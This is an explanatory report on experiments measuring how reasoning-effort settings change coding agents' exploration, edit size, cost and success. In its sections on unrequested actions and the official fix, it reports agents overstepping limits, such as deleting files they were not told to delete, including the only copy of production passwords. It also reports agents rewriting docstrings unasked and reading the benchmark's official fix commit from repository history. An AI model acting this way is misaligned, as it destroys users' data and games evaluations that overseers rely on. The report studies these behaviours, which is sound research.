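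In coding, most results from current models suggest that thinking does not replace action as effort rises. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly twice as many model calls at xhigh as at low on software tasks that it solved at every level. Thinking can still save steps at the bottom of the scale, since some agents took more steps with reasoning off than at low effort. An experiment that compares only "none" with "high" could therefore find little change in the number of calls, even if that number rises steadily from low to xhigh.

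## Experiments on reading, searching and tool calls in coding agents

Coding agents generally read and search more at higher effort. In the most detailed controlled experiment, Badertdinov and Golubev ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code on the same software tasks at four effort levels. From low to xhigh, exploration actions nearly doubled, while edit events rose by about half. Smaller tests on other models mostly show changes in the same direction, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the task, and the choice of model can matter more than the effort level.

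### One model at four effort levels

The tasks were 110 issues in Python projects, dating from March to May 2026, from the SWE-rebench benchmark. For each task, the agent gets a copy of the project, a description of the issue and an environment where it can run code. Opus 4.8 attempted every task twice at each effort level, for 880 runs in total. The table shows averages for the three levels that Badertdinov and Golubev broke down in detail.

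| Measure, per run | Low | Medium | xhigh | Change, low to xhigh | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 31.3 | 35.5 | 54.4 | +23.0 | 16.5 to 27.8 |
| Exploration and reads | 14.4 | 17.8 | 27.1 | +12.7 | 11.0 to 14.5 |
| Edit events | 5.4 | 6.1 | 8.3 | +3.0 | 2.3 to 3.6 |
| Test runs | 4.7 | 4.5 | 5.4 | +0.7 | −1.8 to 2.3 |
| Runs that inspected changes after the last write | 12.7% | 24.1% | 66.8% | +54.1 points | 45.9 to 61.8 |
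| Actions after the last productive step | 6.1 | 4.3 | 5.6 | −0.5 | −5.6 to 2.5 |

The confidence interval is the range of changes that fit the data, given how much the results vary. If it includes zero, as it does for test runs, there may have been no change.

The agent averaged 39.8 actions at high effort. Going from low to medium and from medium to high each added about four actions, but going from high to xhigh added almost 15. Comparing only low with high would therefore show a fairly modest increase of 27%. Anthropic recommends starting at xhigh for coding with this model, so many users may be getting the longer runs.

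From low to xhigh effort, exploration rose by 88% and edit events by 55%. The agent made about 2.7 exploration actions per edit event at low effort, 2.9 at medium and 3.3 at xhigh. This difference in growth is probably not due to chance. If we treat the low-effort averages as exact, the confidence intervals correspond to growth of 76% to 100% for exploration and 43% to 67% for edits, and these ranges don't overlap.

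The agent therefore explored more for each edit at higher effort, but it also made more edits. Percentages alone would hide this increase, because edits fell from 19.9% of the agent's actions at low effort to 15.4% at xhigh.

Exploration accounts for 55% of the extra actions, edits for about 13% and test runs for about 3%. The remaining 29% or so includes inspecting changes, installing packages and running other commands. This breakdown is approximate because one command can contain several test runs. The agent may also have checked its work more than before, even though the number of test runs stayed flat, because the count covers only recognised testing tools. It would not include running a short script that the agent wrote to see whether the bug was gone.

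The agent became much more likely to review its changes before finishing. Badertdinov and Golubev counted the runs in which it used a git command, such as one that lists every changed line, after its last edit to a non-test file. The share rose from about one run in eight to two in three.

One reason to expect narrower edits at high effort is that an agent that reviews its changes can undo the unnecessary ones. This measure can't show whether that happened, because it counts only looks after the last recognised edit outside the test files. If the agent noticed a needless renaming and edited the file to reverse it, the reversal would become the last edit, and the look that prompted it wouldn't count.

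The extra actions don't seem to be aimless activity at the end of a run. The number of actions after the agent's final non-test edit or passing test, whichever came later, barely changed (last row of the table). The interval is wide, though, so an increase of two actions is still possible.

### How the actions were counted

Badertdinov and Golubev sorted the tool calls with a parser, a program that matches patterns in each command. A command that prints part of a file counts as a read, one that looks for a phrase across the project as a search, and one that starts a testing tool as a test. The parser also labels whether the file is a test and whether an edit creates, changes or deletes something.

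The parser agreed with a panel of six language models 82.4% of the time on the type of operation, 77.0% on whether the file was a test, and only 68.8% on the type of edit. No human labelled the sample, so the six models could have made the same mistakes. But the researchers deliberately included many rare and ambiguous commands, so the parser may do better on ordinary runs.

Parser errors are less of a problem for comparing effort levels than for the counts themselves. The model, harness and parser were the same at every level, so errors that occur equally often at low and xhigh would leave the growth rates about right. Parser errors would distort those rates only if effort changed the kinds of commands the agent used.

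Anthropic says that Claude tends to combine several operations into one call at lower effort. If Opus 4.8 did so here, part of the 88% growth in exploration is the same reading spread over more calls. Claude Code probably limits this effect, because Opus 4.7 made 90.5% of its reads there with the built-in reading tool, whose calls are harder to combine than shell commands. Opus 4.8 probably behaves similarly.

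The larger limitation is that the study counts actions, not distinct files. The 12.7 extra exploration actions could be about 13 files that the low-effort agent never opened, or repeat looks at the two files it had already read. Hallie's claim that effort controls how many files Claude reads is therefore plausible but unconfirmed. Some of the extra searching may also have had little to do with understanding the code, since Sun and colleagues found that agents retrieve existing fixes more often at higher effort.

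The edit count has a similar limitation because it includes temporary scripts and repeated attempts at the same line. With three more edit events per run, the final change could be larger, smaller or the same size, and only a count of changed lines would show which.

### GPT-5.5, Opus 5 and Kimi K3

Badertdinov and Golubev also ran GPT-5.5 at two effort levels in their generic harness. Its average number of actions rose 79%, from 24.2 at medium to 43.4 at xhigh, though they give no confidence interval for this change. File reads grew from 26.4% to 27.5% of its actions, while edits fell from 15.8% to 11.2%. The ratio of reads to edits, not counting searches, therefore rose from 1.7 to 2.5. For Opus 4.8, in a different harness, the same ratio rose from 1.2 at low to 1.6 at xhigh.

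GPT-5.5 already inspected its changes regularly at medium effort, where inspection made up 8.5% of its actions, compared with 8.7% at xhigh. The sharp rise in inspection for Opus 4.8 may be particular to that model or to Claude Code.

A much smaller test covers all five effort levels of Claude Opus 5. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, had the model build two programs from scratch in Claude Code, using written specifications. The programs were an ERP core, which keeps a company's accounts and stock records consistent, and a 2D CAD kernel, which handles the geometry in drawing software. They recorded turns, each of which is one model output including any tool calls.

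| Effort | ERP turns | ERP cost | CAD turns | CAD cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | $1.00 | 65 | $6.95 |
| Medium | 18 | $1.85 | 64 | $8.09 |
| High | 20 | $2.71 | 46 | $7.09 |
| xhigh | 30 | $4.37 | 101 | $13.36 |
| Max | 31 | $4.79 | 121 | $15.93 |

On the ERP task, the number of turns rose with each increase in effort. On the CAD task, it fell by more than a quarter between medium and high effort, then more than doubled at xhigh. Liu and colleagues report one result for each task at each effort level, so the dip could be chance. Or the model may have done more in each turn, since the average turn took 42 seconds at high effort and 22 at low.

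The scores were perfect at all five levels on both tasks, so this test can't show whether the extra turns were useful. It is also weak evidence about exploration, because the agent started with a specification and three worked examples rather than an existing codebase, and probably spent most of its turns writing and testing code.

The effect of reasoning effort on Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, depended on the task. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the model with reasoning off and at low, high and max effort on four benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, the average number of turns rose with effort. On τ²-bench, where the agent handles customer-service requests for an airline and a shop, the number of turns hardly changed, but the model generated more tokens because it reasoned for longer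 between roughly the same actions. A likely reason is that a customer-service agent has only a few records to look up, whereas a coding agent usually has many more files it could open.

Zeng and colleagues also sorted what Kimi K3 was doing into eight categories, separately for its reasoning, which the model shows in full, and for its replies and tool calls. At higher effort, the model generally devoted a smaller share of its reasoning to drawing conclusions from information it already had, and more to looking things up, interpreting the results and checking its work. The category that grew most was verification on SWE-bench Verified and retrieval on τ²-bench. Because these are shares of reasoning, growth in retrieval could mean more thought about each lookup rather than more lookups. Once reasoning was on, the mix of activity in replies and tool calls changed comparatively little, so extra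 effort on software tasks mostly made Kimi K3's runs longer.

With reasoning turned off, the model generated about 12 times as many tokens in visible replies and tool calls on SWE-bench Verified and the shop tasks as it did at low effort. Without private reasoning, it appears to have interpreted results in its visible output instead.

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the extra tool calls were just repetition. They had a language model mark the replies and tool calls that a run could have done without, including second reads of an unchanged file and lookups that the agent never used. The unnecessary share did not consistently rise or fall between low and high effort across the benchmarks, so the extra calls weren't clearly more redundant than the rest. The success rate rose from 69.7% at low effort to 78.4% at high, and max effort brought no measurable further gain.

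The judge's markings have some experimental support. When the researchers deleted the marked text from runs on SWE-bench Verified and let the agent continue, it solved the same share of tasks. But the judge worked in hindsight, and a lookup that turned out to be useless may have been reasonable when the agent made it. The researchers therefore count such detours separately from repetition and padding.

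In very long runs, an agent may also reread files because it has lost their contents to context compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the session with a shorter version to make room. This would raise its read count without widening its exploration. *PostTrainBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents train language models, reports that GPT-5.1 Codex-Max used almost twice as many tokens at high effort as at medium. It therefore had to compact its context more often, which the benchmark's developers believe is why it scored lower at high effort.

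### Effort compared with model and harness

Badertdinov and Golubev ran several models and two harnesses on the same 110 tasks, so comparing the averages gives a rough idea of what changes the number of actions most.

| What changes | Setting | Actions per run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, low to xhigh | Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 31.3 to 54.4 | 1.7 |
| Effort, medium to xhigh | GPT-5.5 in the generic harness | 24.2 to 43.4 | 1.8 |
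| Model, Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | generic harness, high effort | 33.2 to 47.6 | 1.4 |
| Model, GPT-5.6 Sol to Opus 5 | generic harness, medium and high effort | 12.8 to 47.6 | 3.7 |
| Harness, generic to Claude Code | Opus 4.8, high effort | 33.2 to 39.8 | 1.2 |

The largest difference is between models from different companies. Opus 5 took 3.7 times as many actions as GPT-5.6 Sol, about twice the effect of the widest effort change in the table. Opus 5 ran at high effort and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium, but correcting for that wouldn't close the gap. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol makes nearly twice as many model calls at xhigh as at low, and doubling its 12.8 actions still gives only about half of Opus 5's total.

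Upgrading to a newer model in the same family can change the number of actions as much as raising effort by one level. Moving from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 at the same level added 14.4 actions, almost exactly what Opus 4.8 gained between high and xhigh in Claude Code. But GPT-5.6 Sol took about half as many actions as GPT-5.5 when both were set to medium.

These gaps partly reflect differences in how the models read code. On one task that both models solved in all five attempts, Opus 5 averaged 25.4 exploration actions and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 4.6. Opus 5 searched for a function and printed only the first 20 matching lines, while GPT-5.6 Sol printed up to 800 lines of a file with one command, so GPT-5.6 Sol may have seen just as much of the code.

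In this comparison, switching the harness changed the action count least, but it greatly changed the methods used. At high effort, Opus 4.8 used the shell command that prints a range of lines for 61.0% of its reads in the generic harness and 2.8% in Claude Code.

Other experiments found larger harness effects. Zeng and colleagues ran Kimi K3 at one effort level in five harnesses and found that it produced more than four times as much reasoning in one as in another on the same tasks. That approaches the effect of effort in their main experiment, where the model generated 6.6 times as many reasoning tokens at max as at low. Some of the harness effect came from faults in the setup. Three harnesses started software tasks in the wrong Python environment, so the agent's code failed to import what it needed and the agent kept retrying, which added tool calls unrelated to effort or to exploring the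 code.

Effort seems to have an effect in the same direction across harnesses. DeepSeek ran V4.1-Flash in three harnesses, including Claude Code and mini-swe-agent, on two coding benchmarks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that output tokens per run rose with every increase in effort in all six combinations of harness and benchmark. These tokens include thinking, so the increase shows longer runs but not necessarily wider exploration.

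Success rates give little indication of how much an agent explores. Badertdinov and Golubev compared 60 pairs of models that shared a harness and had success rates within one percentage point of each other. Every pair differed detectably on at least two of six measures, which included total actions, share of exploration and number of tests. To check for random variation, they also split each agent's own runs into halves, which differed on two or more measures only 6.4% of the time.

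### Why reading goes with failure

In ordinary runs, agents that read more tend to fail more, which could suggest that high effort is counterproductive. In *Code Understanding Is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026) sorted the tool calls in six models' runs on SWE-bench Verified by purpose and compared the number of each kind with whether the agent solved the task. Calls to read or analyse code had the strongest correlation with success, and it was negative (−0.200 on a scale from −1 to 1). The correlation for lines edited was −0.159. Both correlations are weak, and the stronger one accounts for about 4% of the variation in success.

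Balepur and colleagues attribute the link between reading and failure to task difficulty. SWE-bench Verified includes human estimates of how long each issue would take a developer to fix. On issues with longer estimates, the agents read, analysed, edited and tested more, and agents also fail more often on harder issues. Difficulty therefore produces this link even if reading does no harm. These results don't measure the effect of effort, because the researchers didn't compare the same model at different effort levels.

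The correlation could be misleading. Suppose, for example, that an agent attempts an easy bug and a hard one many times at two effort levels.

| Task and effort | Average reads | Solved if effort helps | Solved if effort hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy bug, low | 4 | 90% | 90% |
| Easy bug, high | 8 | 92% | 88% |
| Hard bug, low | 20 | 40% | 40% |
| Hard bug, high | 36 | 50% | 30% |

Higher effort raises the success rate on both bugs in the "helps" column and lowers it on both in the "hurts" column. Yet in both columns, runs with many reads fail far more often than runs with few, because most of the reading happens on the hard bug. Only comparing low and high effort on the same bug shows whether higher effort helps or hurts.

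Balepur and colleagues also built artificial tasks whose size they could control. In one set, they enlarged a program by adding functions that the agent didn't need to change. The agents used more calls to read and analyse the code as the program grew, but their accuracy stayed close to perfect. In another, the agent had to move the code that two classes shared into a common parent and leave only the differences behind. As the classes grew from 5 to 200 lines, reading and analysis rose sharply and accuracy fell. The agents usually kept the program working but failed to find all the matching lines. Accuracy fell only in this second set, where the code was also hard to understand.

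The same problem affects records of everyday use, where people choose the effort level themselves. Hallie advises raising the level after a failed run if Claude skipped a file. If users follow that advice, high-effort runs will include many tasks the agent has already failed once. The records could then show more reading and more failures at high effort, even if the higher setting made the agent more likely to succeed on every task.

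## Experiments on the size of edits and on unrequested changes

On small bug fixes, setting a model's reasoning effort to high has little consistent effect on how much code it changes unnecessarily. Telling the model to preserve existing code has about ten times as much effect. On open-ended research tasks, agents make far larger edits at higher effort, but those tasks call for ambitious changes. Several groups tested agents for unrequested actions in 2026, though none appears to have compared effort levels.

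### Bugs with a known smallest fix

Zhu and colleagues measured how far the finished code went beyond the smallest fix, rather than counting edit events. They took 400 Python problems from BigCodeBench, a benchmark that supplies a correct solution and tests for each problem, and used a program to plant one or two bugs in each solution. A typical bug swaps `<` for `<=`, shifts a list index by one, or flips `True` to `False`. They kept a broken function only if it failed its tests.

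The functions average about ten lines, and the smallest fix is to reverse the planted change. Half of these fixes change a single token, and none changes more than two lines. A token here is a unit of Python code, such as a name, number or bracket, not one of the word pieces that a language model reads.

Let C be the broken function, G the smallest fix and M the model's repair. The distance d between two versions is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the token count of the longer version. The measure of over-editing is then

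excess distance = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

A value of zero means that the model changed as much code as the smallest fix requires. The averages below cover only repairs that pass the tests, because a model that changes nothing would otherwise score well.

Suppose the broken function is a version of the sales report from the first section:

```python
total = 0
for day in range(1, days_in_month):
    total += sales[day]
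return total
```

This code has 21 tokens, not counting line breaks and indentation. The smallest fix inserts `+` and `1` after `days_in_month`, so d(G, C) is 2/23, or 0.087. Suppose a model also adds `if not sales: return 0` at the top, in case there are no sales. The check adds six tokens, so d(M, C) is 8/29, or 0.276. The excess distance is 0.189, close to the average in the study.

The second measure, added cognitive complexity, is the complexity of the model's repair minus that of the smallest fix. Cognitive complexity is a score for how hard code is to follow. It rises by one for each loop or branch, and by more for a loop or branch nested inside another. In the example, the smallest fix scores 1 for its loop and the model's repair scores 2, so the added complexity is 1. If the model had put the check inside the loop, the added complexity would be 2.

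To test whether these measures match what developers care about, Zhu and colleagues showed three experienced programmers 100 pairs of working repairs. Excluding ties, the majority found the repair with the smaller excess distance easier to review in 94.8% of pairs. They found the repair with less added complexity easier to review in 72.7%.

The researchers strip out code comments before measuring distance, so this study wouldn't detect it if a model writes longer comments at higher effort, as Anthropic says it might.

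### Reasoning off and reasoning high

The table shows the mean excess distance for eight of the models. "High" is the highest reasoning effort available, or a budget of 10,000 thinking tokens for the Claude models. The lower setting is no reasoning, except for GPT-5, which ran at minimal effort. The last two columns come from runs with an added instruction to preserve the original code.

| Model | Off | High | Off, told to preserve | High, told to preserve |
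|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.070 | 0.075 | 0.056 | 0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.101 | 0.094 | 0.066 | 0.059 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.115 | 0.097 | 0.065 | 0.048 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.129 | 0.145 | 0.082 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.267 | 0.182 | 0.254 | 0.157 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.299 | 0.299 | 0.157 | 0.159 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.327 | 0.395 | 0.285 | 0.226 |
| GPT-5 | 0.397 | 0.438 | 0.270 | 0.228 |

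The choice of model affected excess distance far more than the reasoning setting did. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4's excess distance was more than five times Opus 4.7's. The largest change from reasoning in the table was about a third, for Qwen3.

Of the 20 models in the full results that were run both with and without reasoning, 12 had a smaller excess distance with reasoning and eight had a larger one. On average, reasoning lowered it by 0.006, which is small compared with the overall mean of 0.195. The comparison is imperfect because reasoning also changes which bugs a model fixes. But when Zhu and colleagues looked only at bugs that a model fixed both with and without reasoning, they also found that the effect depended on the model.

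Reasoning had just as inconsistent an effect on added complexity, which fell from 1.22 to 0.92 for DeepSeek V3.2 but rose from 0.79 to 1.02 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's excess distance hardly changed, so it changed about as much code with reasoning on, but the resulting code had more branches and nesting.

These results give little support to either expectation from the first section. If more effort generally widened or narrowed edits, most of the models should have moved noticeably in the same direction. The study compares only the two ends of its scale, so some models may still make their smallest edits at medium effort. It also doesn't test the xhigh and max levels that many coding agents now offer.

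### Telling the model to preserve the code

The basic prompt asks the model to "Fix and complete my function", and the word "complete" may have encouraged some models to add things. The preservation prompt differs only in adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible".

That clause cut the mean excess distance from 0.195 to 0.131 and reduced the added complexity by 26.6%. The excess distance fell in all 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The share of functions the models repaired also rose by 2.3 percentage points. GPT-5.5 at high effort nearly halved its excess distance, while Opus 4.7, which already made small edits, changed little.

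Reasoning may help more once the prompt contains this instruction. With the instruction, 13 of the 20 models had a smaller excess distance with reasoning on, and the average reduction grew to 0.021, though the two versions of Qwen3 account for over half of that. For GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, reasoning enlarged edits under the basic prompt but shrank them under the preservation prompt, perhaps because reasoning helps a model pursue whatever it takes the goal to be. Zhu and colleagues think that models treat a plain request for a fix as a request for robust code, and more thinking about robustness could well lead them to add more checks.

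Stricter instructions work even better. Qwen3-14B, a smaller open model, had an excess distance of 0.123 under the basic prompt, 0.074 with the preservation clause, and 0.024 when the prompt limited it to three edited lines. It repaired about as many functions under this limit (79.3%) as under the basic prompt (79.0%).

Developers can also train a model to make smaller edits. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning with this reward:

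reward = 0.1 − excess distance, if the repair passes its tests; −0.2 if it fails

A working repair with an excess distance above 0.3 therefore gets a lower reward than a failed one. On kinds of bug that the training hadn't included, the resulting model had an excess distance of 0.050 and repaired 78.2% of the functions. Another copy, rewarded only for passing the tests, had an excess distance of 0.189 and repaired 73.5%. This result fits the simplified reward model from the section on training, and it means a developer could train a model to prefer small edits at every effort level.

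### From a single function to an agent

Each model in this study received one broken function and returned a repaired one in a single reply, without reading other files or running tests as an agent would. The results therefore show how more thinking affects an edit, but not how more exploration does.

That gap matters because of the kind of code the models added. GPT-5.5 sorted 530 working repairs with very large excess distances into overlapping categories. In 64.2% of them, the repairing model had added broad checks or fallbacks, and in 63.2% it had solved the task a different way instead of patching the existing code. Extra features, such as more elaborate plots, appeared in 23.6%.

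An agent could find out whether many of those checks are useful. In the sales report example, it could open the file that supplies `sales` and see that the check is pointless because the data is never empty. An agent that reads more at high effort might therefore add less. Or it might find that the data is sometimes empty, add the check, and make the same change in three other files. Neither could happen in this study, and no edit could spread beyond the function.

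Some evidence suggests that working as an agent doesn't by itself stop models from over-editing. *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, which also uses bugs with known fixes, measures what share of a model's edits were necessary. Models such as GPT-5.1-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking passed more than 76% of the tests, but fewer than 45% of their edits were necessary, even when the prompt asked for minimal debugging. Letting models debug over several rounds or as agents didn't substantially improve that share.

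Agents may even over-edit for a reason that doesn't apply to single replies. *Reducing AI-Generated CodeSlop via Agent Trajectory Minimization* attributes much of the bulk in agents' code to their search for a solution, in which they try and abandon ideas but leave pieces of the failed attempts in the final change. If so, the longer runs that come with higher effort give an agent more chances to leave such code behind, though the extra inspection that Opus 4.8 did at xhigh could offset this.

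### Tasks that ask for large changes

In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) did count edited lines at every effort level, though on a very different kind of task. An agent gets four hours on one graphics processor to improve the training algorithm in a research codebase that trains or modifies an AI model. It can change anything except the evaluation. The researchers then run the agent's code from scratch for up to 12 hours and score the model it produces. A score of 0.1 matches the original code's result, and 1.0 is the best possible.

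Three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) attempted ten such tasks in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, at six reasoning effort levels from none to max. The median configuration edited 18 lines at the lowest level and 246 at the highest. The number of evaluations it ran to test its ideas during its four hours also rose, from four to 16.

The increase for any one model could be quite different from the increase in the median. Each effort level had only three configurations, one for each version of GPT-5.6, so the median is the middle one, which can be a different model at each level. The median cost for the ten tasks was $17 at none, from Luna, and $346 at max, from Terra. Sol's cost less than doubled between none and max.

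Chi and colleagues also had a language model sort the submissions by what they changed. Some changed only the setup of the training run, for example by training for longer or adjusting the learning rate. Others changed the learning algorithm, for example by replacing the quantity that training minimises. The share that changed the learning algorithm rose from 8.0% at the "none" setting to 64.0% at "max". Part of this increase may come from a change in the mix of models. Only Codex offers "none", so the 8.0% covers GPT-5.6 alone, while the 64.0% also covers Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. From "low" to "max", where the same five models ran at both levels, the share rose from 39% to 64%.

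The task called for these bigger changes. Submissions that changed the learning algorithm scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for those that adjusted only the run. Stronger models made such changes more often, so the changes may not explain the whole difference. In Codex, the mean score rose from 0.094 at the lowest effort level to 0.204 at the highest.

Whether a large edit is welcome depends on the request. In one submission, the agent replaced code for one-shot pruning, which removes some of a model's weights in a single pass, with a three-stage process that also retrained the model. This cut perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 53.4 to about 13. The benchmark task was to get the best possible result, so the larger change was appropriate, but a new training pipeline would have been an unwelcome surprise to someone who had asked only for a fix to the pruning step.

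The number of lines changed also doesn't show how ambitious a change is. Chi and colleagues point out that an agent can replace a learning rule in one line, or reorganise a thousand lines without changing the training procedure.

Small edits at low effort also weren't always a sign of restraint. Of the 290 attempts in the study, 19 scored zero, 12 of them at the two lowest effort levels. All 19 ended without crashing or being cut off, but none produced a usable result. Eight left no usable change to the code, including four where the agent quit early and left an empty workspace. The other 11 submitted a complete change, but the long training run that followed produced no valid model, usually because it didn't save one that the evaluator could load. Counting edited lines without checking for failures like the first eight could make an agent that gave up look careful.

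### Tests of unrequested actions

To measure overreach, researchers must decide beforehand what the agent may do. For *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 500 tasks with such limits. Each task is harmless and can be completed within its limits, but it also contains traps. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a directory of five files. Two are rubbish, and one is an old-looking file that holds the only copy of some production passwords. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five.

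A program checks each run against fixed rules, and a run counts as overeager if it triggers at least one trap. The table gives the percentage of overeager runs for the three models that ran in all four harnesses.

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
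| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The same model was 25 times as likely to overreach in Claude Code as in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues say OpenHands' rates are low because it asks before continuing. OpenHands completed 74.8% of the tasks and Claude Code completed 69.9%, so doing less of the work doesn't explain the low rates. The OpenHands figures, however, leave out runs that timed out.

This result is some indirect evidence that an agent may overreach more at high effort because it asks fewer questions. But a harness that always asks is a much stronger safeguard than a model that sometimes does, so the effort setting could have a far smaller effect.

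The prompt matters here too, as it did for over-editing. On 76 pairs of tasks in Claude Code, the researchers removed a passage that stated what the agent was allowed to do. The overeager rate rose from 0.0% to 17.1% for GLM-4.6 and from 3.9% to 15.8% for Sonnet 4.6. The researchers had picked these tasks by hand. The effect was much weaker in the full benchmark, where they also varied features such as the prompt's style and the number of distracting files, and the difference for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 points.

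*ScopeBench* (2026) tests agents on security work with limits such as not creating new accounts. It finds no significant difference in how often agents break the limits when given a terse, casual statement of them or a formal document listing what is in and out of scope. Developers may therefore gain more from stating the limits than from refining the wording.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) covers smaller unrequested changes. The agents do routine jobs such as filling in a missing function, moving a function to another file or deleting a file. When GPT-5 filled in functions, it altered the docstring, the text that describes what the function should do, in 59.3% of cases in OpenHands and 50.5% in another harness, smolagents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code did so in 2.2% of cases. Altering a docstring may change only a line or two, so an agent can make unrequested changes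 often even when its edits are small.

On the same tasks, no combination of model and harness modified unrelated files in more than 3.2% of cases. Agents were less careful on file-management tasks, where GPT-5 deleted files it had not been told to delete in 16.5% of cases in OpenHands and 24.0% in smolagents.

The benchmark also measures reading, but this measure would be a poor guide to the effect of effort. It counts a run as a failure if the agent misses a file it needed or opens one it didn't need. If an agent missed fewer files at high effort but opened more unnecessary ones, the failure rate could stay the same even though the agent's behaviour had changed a great deal.

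### Why one effort level isn't enough

These tests compare models, harnesses and prompts. No published test appears to have measured unrequested changes at several effort levels with everything else held fixed, perhaps because few studies measure unrequested changes at all. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey from July 2026, lists only one paper in its category for measurements of scope creep, the study by Qu and colleagues.

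Measuring how often an agent makes unrequested changes at one effort level doesn't show how often it would make them at another. An agent that makes them in 10% of runs at high effort could make them in 3%, 10% or 20% of runs at low effort. Comparing two models doesn't isolate the effect of effort either, because the models differ in how they edit and often in their default effort levels.

A proper test would run the same agent on the same tasks at each effort level and record how many actions it takes, since overreach could rise simply because runs get longer. Suppose every action has a 0.3% chance of going beyond the request, whatever the effort level. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 averaged about 31 actions per run at low effort and 54 at xhigh, so it would overreach in about 9% and 15% of runs, respectively. Users would see overreach more often at xhigh even though the agent's judgement about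 each action was no worse.

By the usual statistical standards, detecting a difference of that size takes about 450 runs at each effort level, so the 500 tasks that Qu and colleagues built would be enough. The test should also include prompts with and without a statement of what the agent may do. In Claude Code, GLM-4.6 never overreached on the 76 paired tasks when the prompt included that statement, so lowering the effort could not have reduced its overreach there.

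## The same tasks at every effort level: cost, checking and success

Agents work longer at higher effort, even on tasks they can already solve at low effort. Much of the extra work goes into checking their own results and looking up somebody else's solution if one exists. Success rates usually rise too, but some benchmark scores overstate the gain. The broadest evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, who ran eight models on the same tasks at several effort levels. They didn't measure edit size or unrequested changes, so their results mostly concern how much an agent does and whether the extra work is worthwhile.

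The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and four open models. Each attempted 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 44 software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, with the same prompts and harness at every effort level. The open models were tested up to max, but the closed models only up to xhigh because max would have cost too much. Each model attempted each task only once per level, so a difference of a few tasks between two levels could easily be due to chance.

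### The cost of tasks that every level solves

Sun and colleagues selected the tasks that a model solved at every effort level, to see what higher effort does when low effort is enough. On those SWE-Bench Pro tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 14.7 model calls at low effort and 28.4 at xhigh. This 1.9-fold increase is close to the 1.7-fold increase in actions that Badertdinov and Golubev found for Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. Sol's cost per task rose much more, from $0.27 to $1.24.

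Cost rises faster than the number of calls because the model processes the whole conversation again at each call. If every call adds the same amount of text, doubling the calls roughly quadruples the input. Sol's input charges rose 3.5-fold, from $0.17 to $0.60, roughly the square of the increase in calls. The other $0.54 of the increase in total cost was for text the model generated, including its reasoning.

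On Terminal-Bench, the cost of always-solved tasks rose less, by a factor of 2.5 for Sol and 3.0 for Sonnet 5. Sun and colleagues also analysed published runs on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks with four runs per task at each effort level. For all five models they could compare, the cost of always-solved tasks rose with every step in effort. Input made up 69% to 91% of the cost at each level, and reasoning made up at most 15% where the records showed it. Someone who raises a coding agent's effort is therefore paying mainly for a longer run and only a little for reasoning.

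How much a user saves by lowering the effort depends on the harness. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) used one program to adjust Sonnet 5's effort on the same five tasks in two harnesses. The program cut costs by about 19% in Claude Code and 75% in DeepSeek's harness, which turned on heavy reasoning for every request by default. All 15 of the cheaper runs in DeepSeek's harness still succeeded.

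### When reasoning is off

Turning reasoning off can make a run longer. On tasks it solved at every effort level, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 model calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and the longer runs cost 4.6 times as much. Sun and colleagues don't say which of the two agent benchmarks these figures come from. Turning reasoning off saved Luna the cost of reasoning, but raised its input charges about twelvefold.

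*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It argues that an agent with too little reasoning uses its tools reactively, exploring shallowly, repeating calls and ordering its steps poorly. A model that can't plan in its reasoning before acting has to try something, look at the result and try again.

More calls therefore don't necessarily mean wider or deeper exploration. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Opus 4.8 tried to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers. With reasoning off, it skimmed the literature and wrote papers that the researchers found inscrutable. At xhigh effort, its literature reviews and writing were better, but the reasoning-off runs were only trials on the same two papers.

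An agent can solve fewer tasks at low effort than with reasoning off. Inkling solved 42.7% of the Terminal-Bench tasks with reasoning off, 31.5% at low effort and 37.1% at max. On SWE-Bench Pro, it solved 63.6% with reasoning off and 18.2% at low. Comparisons that use "none" as the baseline can therefore be misleading about success as well as the number of calls.

### Looking up the official fix

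SWE-Bench Pro takes its tasks from real projects whose developers have already made the change the agent has to make. In the original setup, the agent's copy of the project still contained later history, including the commit (a saved set of changes) with the official fix. Sol read that commit on seven of the 44 tasks (15.9%) at low effort and 33 (75.0%) at xhigh.

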